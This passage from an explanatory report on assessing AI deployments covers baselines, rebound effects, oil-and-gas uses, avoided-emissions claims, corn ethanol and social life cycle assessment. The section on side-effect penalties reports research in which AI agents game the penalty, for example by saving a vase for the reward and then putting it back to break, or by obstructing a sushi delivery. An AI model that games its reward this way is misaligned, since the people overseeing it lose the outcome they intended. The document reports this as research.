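The main objection to consequential LCA is that its results depend on economic models that other experts may reject. Even the emissions from the chatbot's 2 kWh are open to argument. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, points to American utilities that have cited demand from data centres as a reason to keep coal plants open. Luccioni and colleagues note that technology companies' long-term power contracts help to finance new wind and solar farms. The 2 kWh cause about 2 kg of emissions if the extra demand keeps a coal plant open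 longer, but almost none if it pays for a wind farm. Plevin and colleagues concede that consequential results are uncertain and vary with the scenario, but they still consider the approach conceptually superior. This seems right for a decision to deploy, because a rough estimate of what the deployment will change is more useful to the housing office than a precise estimate of its share of a total.

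### The choice of baseline

To estimate a change, an analyst needs a baseline, which is the situation without the deployment. Suppose a delivery firm's vans emit 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The firm buys an AI routing tool that cuts fuel per delivery by 10%. A year later it is making 6% more deliveries, so the vans emit 1,000 × 0.90 × 1.06 = 954 tonnes. The estimate of how much the tool has reduced emissions depends on which baseline the analyst compares this figure with.

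| Baseline | Emissions without the tool (tonnes) | Saving (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| The situation before | 1,000 | 46 |
| The trend, if deliveries would have grown by 6% anyway | 1,060 | 106 |
| The next best alternative: the same growth, with ordinary software that cuts fuel per delivery by 8% | 975 | 21 |

The situation before the tool was introduced is the easiest baseline to document, because the firm has its fuel receipts, but using it attributes the effects of everything else that changed that year to the tool. Using the trend requires a forecast that nobody can check afterwards. The next best alternative is the most useful comparison for a firm that would have bought some kind of software anyway. A company selling the tool has an incentive to choose the comparison that gives 106 tonnes.

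Researchers who try to build AI agents that avoid side effects face the same choice, and they can test it. One common approach is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

d measures how far the agent's surroundings have moved from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) trained simple agents in small grid worlds and compared three baselines. They scored each agent from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired one.

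With the starting-state baseline, the agent has to leave the world as it found it. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent walked to a goal. Because eating the sushi would be an irreversible change, the agent took the dish off the belt. It scored 0 under two of the three measures of distance, whereas an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. A housing office that had to keep everything as it was before the chatbot would have a similar reason to obstruct changes that tenants want, such as a move from letters to text messages.

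The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. This solves the sushi problem, since the customer eats in the baseline too. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Under several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline and the penalties counted saving it as a deviation. These agents scored 0, against 0.98 with no penalty. A housing office would do much the same if it used the chatbot to speed up repairs and then cut the repair budget until waiting times returned to their old trend.

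The stepwise inaction baseline is reset at each step to what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it, and agents with this baseline did well in both tests. But past damage becomes part of the baseline. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is already broken in the baseline by the time it breaks in reality, so Krakovna and colleagues had to simulate the future from both the actual state and the baseline state to catch the delayed effect.

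*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a further flaw in the stepwise baseline. An agent goes shopping and leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise baseline applies the penalty when the agent opens the door, whether or not the agent then closes it, so the agent has no reason to close it. Annual reviews of a deployment could go wrong in the same way. An office that compares each year with the previous one would record the closure of its service counter once, and would get no credit in later reviews for reopening it.

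Inaction can also be a poor standard of safety. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead treats the baseline as what happens by default, which may be bad, and uses it to filter out outcomes the agent did not cause. On this view, if the housing office's telephone line was already failing, the assessor should include the long waits in the baseline and not count them against the chatbot.

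When events are hard to predict, a single baseline may be too precise. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) uses a test environment with chaotic dynamics, runs it many times with and without the agent's actions, and compares the two distributions of outcomes. An assessor could similarly use a range of baselines for the delivery firm. If deliveries would have grown by 0 to 6% without the tool, the saving would be between 46 and 106 tonnes.

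### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Suppose that the routing tool caused all of the growth, because cheaper deliveries attracted more orders. The firm expected to save 100 tonnes and saved 46, or 4.6% of its emissions instead of 10%. The rebound is the share of the expected saving that failed to appear:

(100 − 46) / 100 = 54%

If the orders would have come anyway, there was no rebound. Measuring rebound is therefore as hard as establishing the baseline.

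Economists describe the response with an elasticity, ε, which is roughly the percentage rise in deliveries for each 1% fall in the fuel cost of a delivery. If the tool cuts fuel per delivery by a share x, total fuel use becomes (1 − x)^(1 − ε) times its old level. For the delivery firm, ε is about 0.55. If ε were 1, the saving would disappear, and if it were above 1, the fleet would burn more fuel than before. This last case is called Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that coal consumption rose as coal use became more efficient.

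The extra deliveries are a direct rebound, in which people use more of a service because it has become cheaper. Luccioni and colleagues distinguish this from indirect rebound, in which people spend the money they save on something else. The vans' 46-tonne cut in emissions corresponds to about 17,000 litres of diesel, or €25,500 at €1.50 a litre. If the firm's owners spend that money on goods that cause 0.3 kg of emissions per euro, they add 7.7 tonnes, and the total rebound rises to 62%. Economy-wide rebound is harder to quantify. Cheap delivery might lead shops to close and warehouses to spread along the motorways, and some of the resulting emissions would come from industries that have never used the tool. Luccioni and colleagues note that these effects can be particularly large for technologies with many uses, such as the steam engine and the internet.

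Some effects work through time instead of money. A household that buys a robot vacuum cleaner may use the time it saves to read or to drive to the shops. Targeted advertising is different because its purpose is to increase consumption. Under the definition of a side effect used for deployments, the extra sales are the intended function and the emissions from making the goods are a side effect.

### How large is the rebound from AI?

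Luccioni and colleagues argue that more efficient AI will not reduce environmental harm by itself, because business incentives, policy and habits determine what people do with the gains. They point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though each generation of chips does more work per unit of electricity. Total consumption by data centres has also risen, even as they have become more efficient.

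These trends are compatible with a large rebound but do not prove one, since demand might have grown just as fast without the efficiency gains. For example, Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*, report that the workload of the world's data centres grew by 340% between 2015 and 2022, while their energy use, excluding cryptocurrency, grew by 20–70%. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by 62–73%. At 2015 efficiency, the 2022 workload would have needed nearly 900 TWh, but it actually used 240–340 TWh. Efficiency prevented most of the potential increase if people would have streamed and stored as much anyway, but the rebound exceeded 100% if cheaper computing caused all of the growth. Rottenberg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, although their data are consistent with both.

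Luccioni and colleagues also discuss some evidence against a large rebound. They cite Koomey and Masanet (2021), who note that alarming forecasts of computers' electricity use during the dot-com boom were wrong, partly because forecasters underestimated efficiency gains. They also cite Sorrell's criticism that Jevons' paradox oversimplifies the links between efficiency, growth and behaviour, and they accept that it holds only under certain conditions. In one study based on Google's data, AI-assisted navigation in Google Maps reduced emissions by 3.4% on average. That saving would vanish if easier navigation led people to drive 3.5% further, which seems a large increase to expect from better routes. However, other researchers have found that automating household and office tasks increases overall resource use.

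The elasticity of demand for AI services is unknown, and *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for empirical study of how demand responds to lower costs and better capabilities. This response is harder to estimate than it is for deliveries, because a cheaper model is often also a better one that people use for new tasks, while a shorter route doesn't change the parcel. Electricity is also only part of the price of an AI service, so saving electricity alone might lower the price very little, while an improvement that lets one chip serve ten times as many users could lower it a lot.

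### AI in oil and gas extraction

A deployment can use little energy itself and still cause large emissions if it makes a polluting product cheaper. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about AI's own footprint and about its environmental benefits both neglect such uses. According to an industry analysis cited in the paper, AI and other digital tools can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10–20%.

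Luccioni and colleagues describe a contract under which Microsoft's AI would help Exxon Mobil raise production in Texas and New Mexico by 50,000 barrels a day. A group of Microsoft employees estimated that the extra production could cause up to 640% more emissions than Microsoft aimed to remove from the air that year. Microsoft did not include these emissions in its carbon accounts.

Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning 50,000 barrels a day releases 7.8 million tonnes a year. A consequential analysis also includes how other producers respond. Extra oil lowers the price a little, and some competitors then pump less. If every additional barrel displaced 0.6 of a barrel elsewhere, the net increase would be about 3.1 million tonnes a year. That is still a very large side effect for a software contract, but the estimate depends heavily on the 0.6, which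 has to come from a model of the oil market.

There is little direct evidence on what AI does in oilfields. For a case study in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) interviewed one petroleum engineer and one climate policy specialist. The engineer reported that India's state oil company had used AI to choose three drilling sites and that all three wells were productive. Both experts mentioned benefits such as detecting methane leaks, but thought that companies mainly use AI to increase production. The policy specialist added that technology companies leave services to oil and gas firms out of their climate targets. Schön and colleagues present the interviews as illustrations and warn against generalising from them.

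Kunkel and colleagues want AI companies to report these downstream emissions. Reporting would reveal the scale of the business, but an attributional account would need a rule for dividing each barrel's emissions among the oil company, the software supplier and the motorist who burns the fuel. If all three report the full amount, the total will include it three times. A consequential estimate needs no such rule, because it measures only how much less oil the world would burn without the contract.

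### Claims of avoided emissions

Technology companies often say that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. A sound calculation would look like this:

avoided emissions = (emissions without AI − emissions with AI) × share of the difference due to AI − AI's own emissions

The first bracket requires a baseline and should include any rebound. The share matters when AI is one of several causes, and published claims sometimes use a share of 100%.

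Joshi, an energy analyst whose report campaign groups commissioned, describes an example from Google's 2025 environmental report. Google associated its Solar API, which uses image recognition to map how much sun a roof receives, with a reduction of 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. It compared this with about 1,000 tonnes from running the service, a ratio of 6,000 to one. According to the footnotes, the 6 million tonnes are all the emissions avoided by the solar panels, including by panels that owners would have installed without the tool. The ratio therefore doesn't measure the tool's own effect, which the claim greatly exaggerates. But the tool would still offset its own emissions if it were responsible for more than one in 6,000 of the installations, which is quite likely.

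Google's repeated claim that AI could reduce global emissions by 5–10% by 2030 rests on weaker evidence. The company used the figure as recently as April 2025 in policy proposals for the European Union. Joshi traced it to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients.

In September and October 2025, Joshi audited eight prominent documents, including reports by Google, Microsoft and the International Energy Agency (IEA), and found 154 claims of climate benefits.

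| Evidence cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic papers | 26% |
| Corporate publications | 29% |
| Media, NGOs, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Only four of the claims concerned general-purpose chatbots and similar tools, which Joshi expects to cause most of AI's growth in energy use. The other 150 concerned narrower systems, such as those that forecast wind power. The split is partly due to his definitions, which count a language model trained for a narrow purpose as "traditional" AI. Still, the benefits of a wind forecast cannot justify the emissions of a chatbot, because a company can deploy either one without the other.

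The audit shows that the claims are poorly documented, but a claim without a citation may still be true. Joshi also left out the modelling behind the global totals, so his count does not refute the IEA's conclusion that widespread use of AI in the energy sector could save far more emissions than data centres cause, even with some rebound. That conclusion describes a potential that depends on governments and companies creating the right conditions. Rottenberg and colleagues criticise two older industry reports for claiming that digital technology brings net savings elsewhere of up to ten times its own emissions, a figure based partly on extrapolating from small studies to the whole world.

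### Corn ethanol

Biofuel regulators have already tried to write a modelled estimate of a market effect into law. In the 2000s, governments in America and Europe began to reward fuels for low life cycle emissions. Ecometrica's *Consequential and Attributional Approaches to LCA* (2008) warned that carbon reporting for biofuels tended not to distinguish between consequential and attributional LCA, which could lead people to apply the wrong one. The baseline was also open to dispute. *The Climate Impacts of Bioenergy Systems Depend on Market and Regulatory Policy* (2010) points out that, instead of making biofuel from plant material, people can burn it for heat and electricity, possibly at a lower cost per tonne of carbon dioxide saved, or leave it in place to store carbon.

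The usual attributional calculation put emissions from American corn ethanol about 20% below those from petrol, at 74 g of CO2 equivalent per megajoule compared with 92 g. Farming and distilling cause emissions, but the corn absorbs carbon dioxide as it grows.

Searchinger and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change*, used a model of world agriculture to simulate an increase of 56 billion litres a year in American ethanol production. In the model, this diverted the corn from 12.8 million hectares away from food and animal feed. Prices rose, and farmers in Brazil, China, India, the United States and elsewhere ploughed up 10.8 million hectares of forest and grassland. The plants and soil on this land released an average of 351 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per hectare, or 3.8 billion tonnes in total. Spread over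 30 years of ethanol production, these emissions added 104 g per megajoule of fuel, which brought ethanol's total to 177 g, almost twice the figure for petrol. It would take 167 years of driving on ethanol to make up for the emissions from the cleared land.

Later estimates of the land-use term were mostly lower, but they did not converge. Hertel and colleagues (2010) arrived at 27 g with a different economic model, which allowed for higher yields, for by-products that replace animal feed, and for people eating less as prices rise. An inventory that covered only the climate would count this reduction in eating as an improvement. Plevin and colleagues (2010) varied the assumptions in a simpler model and found that 95% of the results lay between 21 and 142 g. Scully and colleagues (2021) put the term at only 3.9 g. Lark and colleagues (2022) used data on what American farmers had planted and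 concluded that ethanol's total emissions were probably at least 24% higher than petrol's, though other researchers disputed their methods.

Regulators had to choose a value before there was agreement. California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard scores every fuel by its emissions and makes suppliers of high-scoring fuels buy credits from suppliers of low-scoring ones. In 2009 the state's Air Resources Board set the land-use term for corn ethanol at 30 g. Average Midwest ethanol, with direct emissions of 69.4 g, then scored 99.4 g, slightly worse than petrol at 95.9 g. In 2015 the board averaged 30 runs of an updated model and lowered the term to 19.8 g. That change alone would have lowered the ethanol's score to 89.2 g, better than petrol.

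A 2007 federal law obliged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to count significant indirect emissions, and required corn ethanol made in new plants to cause at least 20% lower emissions than petrol. In its 2009 proposal, the agency calculated that ethanol from a typical gas-fired plant would cause 5% higher emissions than petrol over 30 years. After revising its models, it announced in 2010 that ethanol from an efficient new plant would cause 21% lower emissions. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction ran from 7% to 32%, so by the EPA's own analysis the chance that the fuel qualified was close to even. A fixed threshold is poorly suited to an estimate this uncertain. Congress had also exempted plants that were already operating or under construction, which limited how much ethanol the decision affected.

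The regulators would not have been neutral if they had refused to use a contested model, because leaving land-use change out of a score amounts to setting its effect at zero, which is below nearly all published estimates. Congress nevertheless did this in 2025, when it excluded indirect land-use change from the calculation of a tax credit for clean fuels produced from 2026 onwards, although California still counts it.

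A fixed term also has a limited effect on behaviour. An ethanol producer can lower its direct emissions by burning less gas, but it cannot lower its land-use term, which depends on world markets. The term makes corn ethanol less attractive in general but gives individual producers no reason to improve.

A standard rebound factor for AI routing tools would have the same weakness, and it would be based on less evidence than the ethanol models, which could draw on decades of data about crops, prices and land. But a delivery firm can run an experiment that the ethanol modellers could not. It can introduce the tool at half of its depots, chosen at random, and compare the growth in deliveries between the two halves. That would measure much of the direct rebound, provided that the depots do not compete for the same customers. Any indirect and economy-wide effects would still have to come from a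 model.

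## Which kinds of effect should the inventory list?

A delivery firm that introduces an AI routing tool at half its depots can measure how fuel use and orders change, but it will learn how the tool affects drivers' hours and accidents only if someone has decided to record them. LCA practitioners, social scientists and AI researchers have drawn up lists of effects that an assessor could start from, but few effects appear on every list.

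### Environmental categories

ISO 14044 has no compulsory list of impact categories. It requires analysts to justify the categories they choose and to cover the environmental issues that matter for the product as fully as the study's goal requires. A company that wants to claim publicly that its product is better than a competitor's needs a sufficiently comprehensive set of categories, so a carbon figure alone is not enough.

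In practice, most analysts adopt a ready-made set. The European Commission's Environmental Footprint method has 16 categories:

| Main concern | Categories |
|---|---|
| Atmosphere | Climate change, ozone depletion |
| Human health | Toxicity (cancer), toxicity (other diseases), fine particles, ionising radiation, smog |
| Ecosystems | Acidification, excess nutrients on land, in fresh water and in the sea, toxicity in fresh water, land use |
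| Resources | Water, minerals and metals, fossil fuels |

None of the 16 categories covers noise, although people who live near a data centre may care more about the noise of its cooling fans than its emissions. Biodiversity has no category of its own either, but several of the 16 affect it, and analysts can report on it separately.

*More than Carbon* (Falk et al., 2025) assessed the training of AI models on Nvidia's A100 chip across 16 impact categories, using primary data about the chip. Electricity caused most of the climate impact of training. Manufacturing the hardware caused most of the impact in some toxicity categories and most of the depletion of minerals and metals.

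The difference matters when an operator decides how often to replace its chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that electricity causes 95% of a computing job's climate impact but only 15% of its metal depletion, and that manufacturing causes the rest. The operator could switch to new chips that use 30% less electricity, but would have to replace both the old chips and the new ones halfway through their lives, which would double the manufacturing burden of each job.

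| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 95 + 5 = 100 | 66.5 + 10 = 76.5 | −24% |
| Metal depletion | 15 + 85 = 100 | 10.5 + 170 = 180.5 | +81% |

An analyst who counted only carbon would recommend the switch without noticing the metals it requires. López-Rauhut and colleagues warn of this trade-off between energy use and semiconductor manufacturing. Their assessment of the speech model Moshi covered energy, water, greenhouse gases and mineral depletion, more than most studies of AI cover, but not toxicity.

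The toxicity results are less certain than the climate results. Scientists understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet much better than how thousands of chemicals reach people and make them ill, and the Commission advises analysts to apply its toxicity models with caution. That is a reason to report a wide range for toxicity rather than leave it out.

### Social life cycle assessment

None of the 16 categories covers wages, privacy or the closure of a service counter. Social life cycle assessment (S-LCA) was designed for effects of this kind. The main guidelines, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) in 2020, start from the people affected instead of a physical flow. They name six groups and 40 subcategories.

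| Group | Subcategories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 11 | Fair pay, working hours, child labour, health and safety |
| Local communities | 9 | Local employment, living conditions, cultural heritage |
| Society | 7 | Corruption, economic development, poverty |
| Consumers | 5 | Privacy, transparency, health and safety |
| Value chain actors, such as suppliers | 5 | Fair competition, supplier relationships |
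| Children | 3 | Schooling, marketing aimed at children |

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 14075, a standard for S-LCA, in 2024. iPoint, a software vendor with an interest in the method's success, says that companies can now have an S-LCA audited and benchmarked against a recognised standard, whereas before they had only voluntary guidance. Two analysts who follow the same standard may still choose different subcategories for the same service.

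Analysts can rarely visit every supplier, so they use databases of social risk. One of the best known, PSILCA, rates the risk of problems such as forced labour or low pay by country and industry. If the housing office's chatbot runs on servers assembled in Malaysia, the analyst can look up the Malaysian electronics industry. The rating indicates how likely a problem is in that industry, but not whether the factory that built these servers treats its workers badly.

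### An assessment of food delivery in Italy

Ruggeri, Zaki and Vinci (2024), in *Towards social life cycle assessment of food delivery*, applied the method to a service that runs on digital platforms. They studied Italy's food delivery industry from when a meal leaves the restaurant until the customer eats it. They chose 13 subcategories across four groups (workers, value chain actors, society and the local community), collected public data on each, and mostly rated them on PSILCA's six-step scale from "no risk" to "very high risk".

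They did not define a functional unit. One delivered meal would have been ideal, they explain, but social effects need not grow in proportion to the number of meals. They cite an argument by Macombe and colleagues that freedom to join a union does not depend on how many shoes a factory sells. This makes sense for union rights, but less so for road accidents, which probably increase with the number of deliveries.

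A rider working about 30 hours a week earned roughly €720 a month after tax, which was above the living wage of €630 but below the median net income of €1,918. Ruggeri and colleagues rated pay a high risk. They rated accidents a medium risk, based on 25 accidents among about 22,500 riders in the first ten months of 2019, or 1.1 per thousand. They also found that the platforms provided too little protective equipment and that food hygiene rules did not require riders to hold the certificate that restaurants need.

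Other ratings rest on data that have little to do with Italian riders. The 32.5% union membership rate covers all Italian workers. The 24% gender pay gap comes from the staff of one company, Glovo, and is not specific to Italy. That gap was rated high risk even though it favoured women, who earned €37,000 against men's €28,000. A national average can also hide abuse in one small industry. The average for forced labour gave a very low risk rating, although prosecutors in Milan had uncovered a subcontracting system that exploited migrant riders through threats and withheld wages.

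The 13 subcategories also leave out the algorithm that the platforms use to rank riders. Ruggeri and colleagues describe how it ranks them by speed, means of transport and other measures, and how the ranking determines which deliveries each rider gets. The algorithm's effects can appear only indirectly, through pay, hours and accidents, so a platform could not use the results to judge whether changing the ranking would help.

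Researchers have used S-LCA to compare a conventional pork line with a pilot robot that uses AI to cut and debone carcasses. They predicted that the robot would improve conditions for workers and the local community, particularly in health and safety, but that less-qualified staff would lose their jobs. They left out consumers and the robot's supply chain. No S-LCA yet appears to follow a chatbot from the people who label its training data to the people who use it.

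### Inventories of harm from AI

AI researchers have built their own lists, mostly without reference to LCA. For the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository (2024), Slattery and colleagues collected more than 700 risks from 43 earlier frameworks and sorted them into seven domains, including discrimination, privacy, human-AI interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. The repository is useful for checking whether an inventory has missed something. But it includes malfunctions and misuse, which an inventory of side effects should keep separate, and it lists risks that other authors have raised, whether or not the harm has occurred.

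Incident databases have the opposite strength. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports of real harm or near misses, many of them from the news. Such databases usually include an effect only if it is an event that somebody noticed and connected to AI, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, so they will not include a housing officer slowly forgetting the tenancy rules.

Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* that audits, impact assessments and certification schemes for AI concentrate on harm to individuals once a system is in use. This focus is another reason that harm early in the supply chain is easy to miss. They propose a table that sorts harms by stage (extracting resources, processing them and deploying the system) and by scale (individuals, groups and whole societies). They place exploitative labour at the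 extraction and processing stages, and the erosion of trust in institutions at deployment. Their examples include children who mine cobalt in the Democratic Republic of Congo and the outsourcing of data labelling to low-income countries such as Kenya.

The inventory should include harm to miners even though the same mines supply laptops and phones. An LCA of a chatbot includes its share of the emissions from a steelworks that also supplies carmakers, so it would be inconsistent to leave out the miners because phone makers buy cobalt too. Thomas and colleagues accept that many of these harms are common to digital products, but see this as a reason to extend existing supply-chain checks to AI.

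*Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (Rohde, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) offers a ready-made list that covers the social, environmental and economic effects of AI. Its 19 criteria and 67 indicators are based on a review of 112 academic publications and eight existing impact assessments. The list is unusually broad and includes the recycling rate of hardware, fair wages along the AI life cycle, the avoidance of addictive design, and whether customers can switch to a competing product. However, many of the indicators record a practice rather than an effect, such as whether the organisation has a code of conduct or a contact person for ethical questions. A housing office could satisfy those indicators while its tenants waited longer for repairs.

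The lists differ in how they treat three harms that often come up in discussions of AI: loss of skill, emotional dependence on a chatbot, and poor conditions for data workers.

| List | Loss of skill | Emotional dependence | Data workers' conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU environmental categories | No | No | No |
| UNEP subcategories | No separate entry | Could fit under consumer health | Yes |
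| Rohde's 67 indicators | Only as an effect on working conditions | Partly, as addictive design | Yes |
| Thomas's table by stage | No | Partly, as manipulation | Yes |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Partly, as loss of autonomy | Yes, as overreliance | Partly, as poor-quality employment |
| Incident databases | Rarely | If it leads to a reported injury | If someone reports a specific case |

**Loss of skill** fits the existing lists worst. Suppose the housing office's staff rely on the chatbot to look up tenancy law, and after three years few of them can answer a difficult question without it. Their pay, hours and safety may have stayed the same, so the UNEP subcategories for workers would show no change. The office would discover the loss only when the chatbot failed. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill,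 2026) describes preliminary evidence that long exposure to language models may reduce mental engagement and impair memory. It also reports that personalised teaching with AI may improve learning, so an inventory should have a neutral heading, such as "skills", for both gains and losses.

**Emotional dependence** is hard to inventory because the same feature can cause both harm and benefit. A companion app may comfort a lonely person and also displace the friendships that would have made the app unnecessary. If its maker sells companionship, the comfort is the intended function and the displaced friendships are a side effect. An assessor could place the dependence under consumer health and safety in the UNEP list, but that heading was designed for any product from toys to medicines, and it wouldn't prompt the assessor to ask about friendships.

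**Data workers' conditions** suit S-LCA well, since low pay, long hours and insecure contracts are among its core subjects. But the data are weak, because most industry statistics group people who label images or moderate violent text with other providers of business services. An analyst using an industry average might therefore rate data labelling by the conditions of better-paid office staff. The AI lists describe the problem more precisely but provide no figures.

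Another gap in nearly all of the AI lists is that they record only harm. Thomas and colleagues chose this deliberately because they think reducing known harm is the most immediate obligation. But an inventory based on a list of harms would leave out benefits such as the housing office's discovery of its damp buildings.

### Which effects have researchers studied?

The lists show what an assessor could look for, but the available evidence covers a much smaller range. Luna Carmeno and colleagues screened 6,655 records and reviewed 1,291 studies, 523 on the environment and 768 on human well-being. Most of the studies were published between 2010 and the end of 2024.

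Studies of energy use and carbon dioxide emissions made up 72% of the environmental sample. Fewer than 5% of the studies addressed water, and few addressed materials, land or biodiversity. The review also sorted the studies by the level at which effects arise: computing, specific applications, or wider systemic change. These levels correspond roughly to the three orders of effect. Of the environmental studies, 58% dealt with applications and only 11% with systemic effects.

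Overall, 82% of the environmental studies portrayed AI's impact as positive and 8% as negative. The figures depend strongly on the level.

| Level of effect | Environmental studies with a positive view |
|---|---|
| Computing | 69% |
| Applications | 92% |
| Systemic change | 53% |

Luna Carmeno and colleagues attribute the optimism largely to the number of studies on applications. This explains only part of it, because the positive share would still have been about 71% if each level had contributed a third of the studies. Selection within each level probably explains much of the rest, since researchers often study applications designed to help the environment, such as smart electricity grids. The reviewers found no study that explicitly assessed whether AI reinforces industries with high emissions, such as fossil fuels. The 82% measures the balance of each study's conclusions and gives a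 small saving in one factory the same weight as a global estimate, so it is not the probability that AI is good for the environment.

Of the studies of well-being, 44% were positive and 46% were negative. Only 1%, or about eight studies, dealt with the social effects of producing AI, such as the treatment of data workers and of communities near mines and data centres. More than half of the well-being studies were conceptual, so even a harm that many authors discuss may rarely have been measured. For existential risk, 86% of the studies were conceptual.

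An assessor who fills in a list from published research will find plenty of figures for electricity, some for employment and very few for skills or friendships. Ruggeri and colleagues chose their 13 subcategories partly because data were available for them. That is understandable for a first study of an industry, but if every assessor does the same, effects that nobody has measured will stay off the list, and nobody will have a reason to start measuring them.

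### Finding effects that are not on any list

The most direct remedy is to ask the people the deployment affects. *Controversy and consensus* (2025), a guide to LCA for emerging technologies, recommends consulting workers and local communities while the analyst is still choosing the boundary, the functional unit and the impact categories. In its example, a plant switches from natural gas to biomass, and an analyst might concentrate on climate change when the neighbours may care more about air quality. In EIA, this consultation is part of scoping.

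*AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024) describes a Stakeholder Impact Assessment for AI projects, in which the project team discusses how the system could affect individuals and society. The workbook offers a set of ethical values to start the discussion, not as a complete inventory. In the housing office, such a discussion with telephone staff might reveal that callers who ask about rent often mention in passing that they have lost their job or are afraid of a partner, which lets staff refer them to other services. Nobody designed the telephone line to produce these referrals, and a list of AI harms would probably not include them, but the office could lose them when tenants switch to the chatbot.

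Consultation reaches only people who are invited and have time to attend. Tenants who have given up contacting the office will not come, nor will the people who labelled the model's training data. Incident reports from similar deployments and the office's own complaints and call records can fill part of this gap. These sources are most useful after deployment, when the assessor can add unexpected effects to the inventory.

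Language models can help to widen the search before then. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, built a system that generates examples of harm from a short description of a planned deployment. It works in four steps:

1. The language model GPT-3 suggests people and groups who could be affected, and the user refines the list.
2. The system sets out a grid, with these groups as rows and problematic behaviours of the AI as columns.
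3. For each cell it writes an unfinished story, in which, for instance, a job applicant is wrongly judged to be unqualified and may suffer harm because of it.
4. Paid crowd workers and GPT-3 complete the stories.

The researchers tried this on five scenarios, including hiring, loan applications and disease diagnosis, and obtained 4,113 completions. They judged only 7% to be meaningless or not to describe a harm. GPT-3 more often described poor service and lost opportunities, while the crowd more often described damage to reputations and to the way groups are portrayed. In a scenario where AI monitors employees' messages, the crowd identified an average of 13.7 different kinds of harm for each affected group, GPT-3 identified 14.1, and the two together identified 19.2.

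The gain from combining crowd and GPT-3 completions is probably smaller than it looks. Each story had three completions from each source, so the combined set was twice as large, and six completions from either source alone might also have produced more kinds of harm than three. The researchers would have needed to compare sets of equal size to show that a mixture is better. Still, the two sources had different emphases, which suggests that using both is worthwhile.

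A more serious limitation for an inventory of side effects is that every story began with an AI error, such as a false positive or a false negative, so the stories mainly covered the consequences of malfunctions. The method could be adapted by changing the columns. For the housing chatbot, they might include "answers correctly and tenants stop phoning" and "answers so quickly that staff no longer learn the rules". Further stories could describe how each group might benefit.

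Nine professionals and academics who work on responsible AI reviewed the results. They found harms and affected groups they thought they would otherwise have missed, but disagreed about when to use the tool. Some preferred to think of harms themselves first, then use it as a check. They also pointed out that it replaces imagining harms with reviewing them. The five scenarios produced an average of more than 800 completions each. At one minute per completion, a reviewer would need almost 14 hours to read one set, before deciding which harms were likely. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-3 and can sort and merge their own suggestions, but someone still has to find out which apply to the tenants of a particular city.

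### Listing the same effect twice

A longer list increases the risk of double counting. ISO 14044 advises analysts to avoid overlapping categories unless the goal of the study requires them. Its example is a study that includes both human health and cancer. Since cancer is part of human health, adding the two would count cancer cases twice.

One flow can legitimately appear in several categories, however. ISO 14044 distinguishes between two cases:

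- Some sulphur dioxide from a power station harms people's lungs and some acidifies soil and lakes. The analyst divides the gas between the two categories, because the same molecule does not do both.
- Nitrogen oxides can help to form smog and later contribute to acid rain. The analyst assigns the full amount to both categories, because the same molecule can do both in turn.

Social effects are harder to separate, because one often causes the next. If the housing office dismisses a telephone operator who earned €28,000, an assessor could record the same chain of events four times, as a lost job, €28,000 of lost income, anxiety about the rent and an increase in inequality. The office also saves €28,000. An assessor who lists that saving as a benefit but omits the operator's loss will mistake a transfer of money for a gain.

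The study of Italian food delivery by Ruggeri and colleagues counted fatal accidents in three places. They had their own subcategory under workers' health and safety. They were also among the 25 accidents that the study used as evidence of violations of employment law and, under society, as evidence of violations of safety standards. Averaging the 13 ratings would give these deaths more influence than the riders' pay, which appears once. Classifying harms by theme can cause a similar problem. Buçinca and colleagues allowed one completion to belong to several categories, so the counts for their scenarios add up to 4,382 although there were 4,113 completions. This is not a problem in a study of which themes come up, but it would distort a total.

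The safest approach is to record each event once and link it to its consequences. In the housing example, the inventory would have one entry for the dismissal, with notes on income, health and inequality, so that readers don't mistake these for separate events. Overlapping entries do less harm in a list that no one intends to add up, so an assessor who is still looking for effects can leave them in and merge them later.

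### A fixed list or a new one for each deployment?

A fixed list makes deployments comparable. If every city that buys a housing chatbot reports the same categories, a buyer can see which product uses less electricity and which leaves more tenants needing to phone. Shared categories also make data cheaper, because a database of social risks is worth building only if many analysts need the same indicators. Most importantly, a fixed list limits the freedom of assessors with a stake in the result, such as a supplier who could otherwise leave out the categories in which its product does badly.

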